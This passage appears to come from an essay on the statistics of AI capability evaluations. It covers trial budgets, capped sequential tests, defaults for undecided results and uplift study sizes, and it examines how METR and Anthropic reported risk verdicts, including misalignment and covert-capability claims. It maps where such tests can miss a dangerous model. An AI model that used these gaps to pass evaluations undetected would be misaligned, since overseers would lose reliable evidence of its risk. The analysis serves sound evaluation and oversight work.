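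The sensitivity depends on how many trials the evaluators run at each level. Suppose they have one set of tasks per level, and the system succeeds 1% of the time on every set at or below its own level. Fifty trials per level give a sensitivity of about 0.5. The chance of noticing that the system has passed the threshold is 39% when it is one level past, 63% at two levels, and 95% only at six. With 300 trials per level, the chance is 95% at one level past.

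If the sensitivity is zero above some level because nobody has written tasks that hard, running more trials will not help. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, had this problem in June 2026 when it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on what the model could do (METR, 2026). The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR concluded that it would need to develop more hard tasks to set the bound.

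Bova and colleagues recommend splitting investment between tests close to the current frontier, which track steady progress, and tests for much more severe dangers, which limit how long a sudden jump can go unnoticed. They say uncertainty about the pace of progress and competition between developers are the two main reasons that testing falls behind. Their model is an aid to reasoning, since nobody has measured *r* for real evaluations, and real capabilities may not line up on one scale.

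Fixed budgets suit scheduled tests well. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment that covered a set period, February 16 to March 16, 2026. The pilot looked at AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally, which tests tied to a public release could miss.

If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, twelve quarterly tests of acceptable models have a 46% chance of at least one. Repeated testing also gives evaluators another chance to catch a danger they missed, as long as newer models keep the capability. Evaluators can therefore require stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but only if the harm that a dangerous model that passes could do before the next test is small or reversible.

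### Release dates, caps and defaults

Outside evaluators usually have a deadline. METR (2026) had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten business days before the model's release in September 2026. METR ran a few tests and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee.

If each attempt takes eight hours and ten can run at once, ten days of continuous testing allow 300 trials. An SPRT capped at 300 trials cannot clear a model if the error limits are 5%, because clearing one takes at least 326 trials, even if the model never succeeds. The capped test can only find the capability present or end undecided.

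The default for undecided results then decides nearly every case. The table shows what follows if undecided results are treated as a reason to hold the model back (caution) or to release it.

| Cap | Default | Model at 1% released | Model at 0.1% held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 trials | Caution | 0% | 100% |
| 300 trials | Release | 34% | 1.6% |
| 628 trials | Caution | 4.7% | 9.6% |
| 628 trials | Release | 10.5% | 2.2% |
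| No cap | None needed | 5.1% | 2.3% |

If the test is capped at 300 trials, withholding every model that is still undecided at the cap amounts to a ban, since even a model that has never succeeded is withheld. Releasing undecided models lets through a third of the models at the danger threshold, although the evaluator designed the test to miss 5%. The choice of default still matters with a cap of 628 trials, but much less. Before setting a cap, the evaluator should therefore check that a run with no successes can finish within it. If it can't, a fixed plan of 299 trials at least gives acceptable models a chance of release, and the evaluator can report its 26% false alarm rate.

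The choice of default also changes developers' incentives to give evaluators access. If the default is release, a developer benefits from limiting access, because a test that ends after ten trials can hardly ever stop a launch. If the default is caution, only a finished test permits release, so the developer has a reason to provide more time, more computing power and better tools. This is a strong argument for defaulting to caution wherever the developer controls the evaluator's access.

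The argument against caution is that it delays access for ordinary users and for security teams that would use the model to find flaws in their own software. A rule that holds back every model may also lose support, and someone may quietly relax it. If the danger threshold is so low that no test can finish within budget, the regulator should admit that it has decided to require safeguards whatever the trials show.

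A third default is to release the model with restrictions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes an example. Anthropic judged that the model fell short of CB-2, its threshold for replacing the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel biological or chemical weapons, but held this judgment "with some uncertainty". The public version kept its predecessor's biological safeguards, while only vetted users received the version with more permissive safeguards. This default protects the public better than unrestricted release does, but it blocks some requests from legitimate users.

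### What developers and evaluators report

The November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 includes some of the numbers needed for these calculations. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its results on two biology and chemistry scenarios, each with 16 participants and a 16-hour time limit. Thirteen participants in one scenario and 14 in the other said they could not have finished in that time without the model. No report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model did not reach CB-2, but complains that readers can't tell what score would have counted as reaching it.

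Sixteen participants provide little evidence of absence. If a score above 3 counts as a success and each participant is an independent trial, no successes in 16 gives a 95% upper bound of 17% on the success rate. Some participants worked in teams, which lowers the number of independent trials. If all 16 had worked in pairs, the bound would be 31%.

Uplift studies, which compare people with and without a model, need more participants than many researchers would plan for. The usual target of 80% power means missing a real effect one time in five, which is a high rate when the effect is dangerous. Suppose 10% of people can complete a harmful task without the model and 30% can with it. Detecting this difference with 80% power takes about 47 people in each group, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. Reducing the chance of missing it to 5% requires 95% power and about 82 people in each group.

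METR also states its published verdicts mostly in words. Its summary for Mythos 5 gives the number of tasks but no number of attempts per task, token limit or error probability. METR judged the model "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, and added that a more confident assessment would take more time, evaluations and information. METR (2026) was uncertain whether Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development, but thought it unlikely.

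Words like "unlikely" are hard to use in a high-stakes decision. If "unlikely" means a 20% probability, the odds are 1 to 4, but a decision with a loss ratio of 100 requires odds of 1 to 100 or lower, so the word would have to mean less than 1% to justify release. Most of the headline claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, take the same form, such as the claim that its models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities".

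In its original review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August report for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

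That review was brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, a doubt that applies to every stopping rule. Without knowing how often a method finds a danger that is present, nobody can calculate the probability of missing one. The review also makes the capability evidence more important, because if limited capability is the main reason the risk is low, the conclusion will have to be revisited as the models improve.

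A dispute over automated research shows what happens when an estimate falls close to a threshold. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic cited the fact that AI had not produced a sustained twofold acceleration in its development. According to Mowshowitz, METR later estimated the acceleration inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as three times. That range includes twofold, so a test with a decision target would have ended undecided. Anthropic did not treat its threshold as crossed for Mythos 5.2, and Mowshowitz objected. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Missing an early warning can do much more harm than acting on a false one, so there is a good case for treating an undecided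 result as a crossing.

Developers have understandable reasons to prefer fixed budgets. Anthropic released new models on June 9, July 24, September 1, September 22 and November 9, 2026, or about one a month. An evaluation with no end date could still be running when the next model is ready. Experts who take part in a 16-hour exercise need to know when to come. Running the same tests on every model also makes the results easier to compare, which matters to a company that judges each model partly by how it differs from the last. Anthropic said it tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly", and a fixed testing period serves the same purpose.

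A developer can still state what its budget can show. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that AI companies do not make structured, standardized claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify or refute. Kaur's template would provide much of what is needed for clean results. It includes the unit of a trial, the exact number of trials and successes, the smallest effect the test could reliably detect, and the claim the design supports. If a harm is too rare for any feasible number of trials, Kaur wants the developer to say so and name the other evidence the decision relies on. The template has no separate entries for the stopping rule, the attempt limit or the default for an undecided result, all of which a reader would need to repeat the calculations for a capped test.
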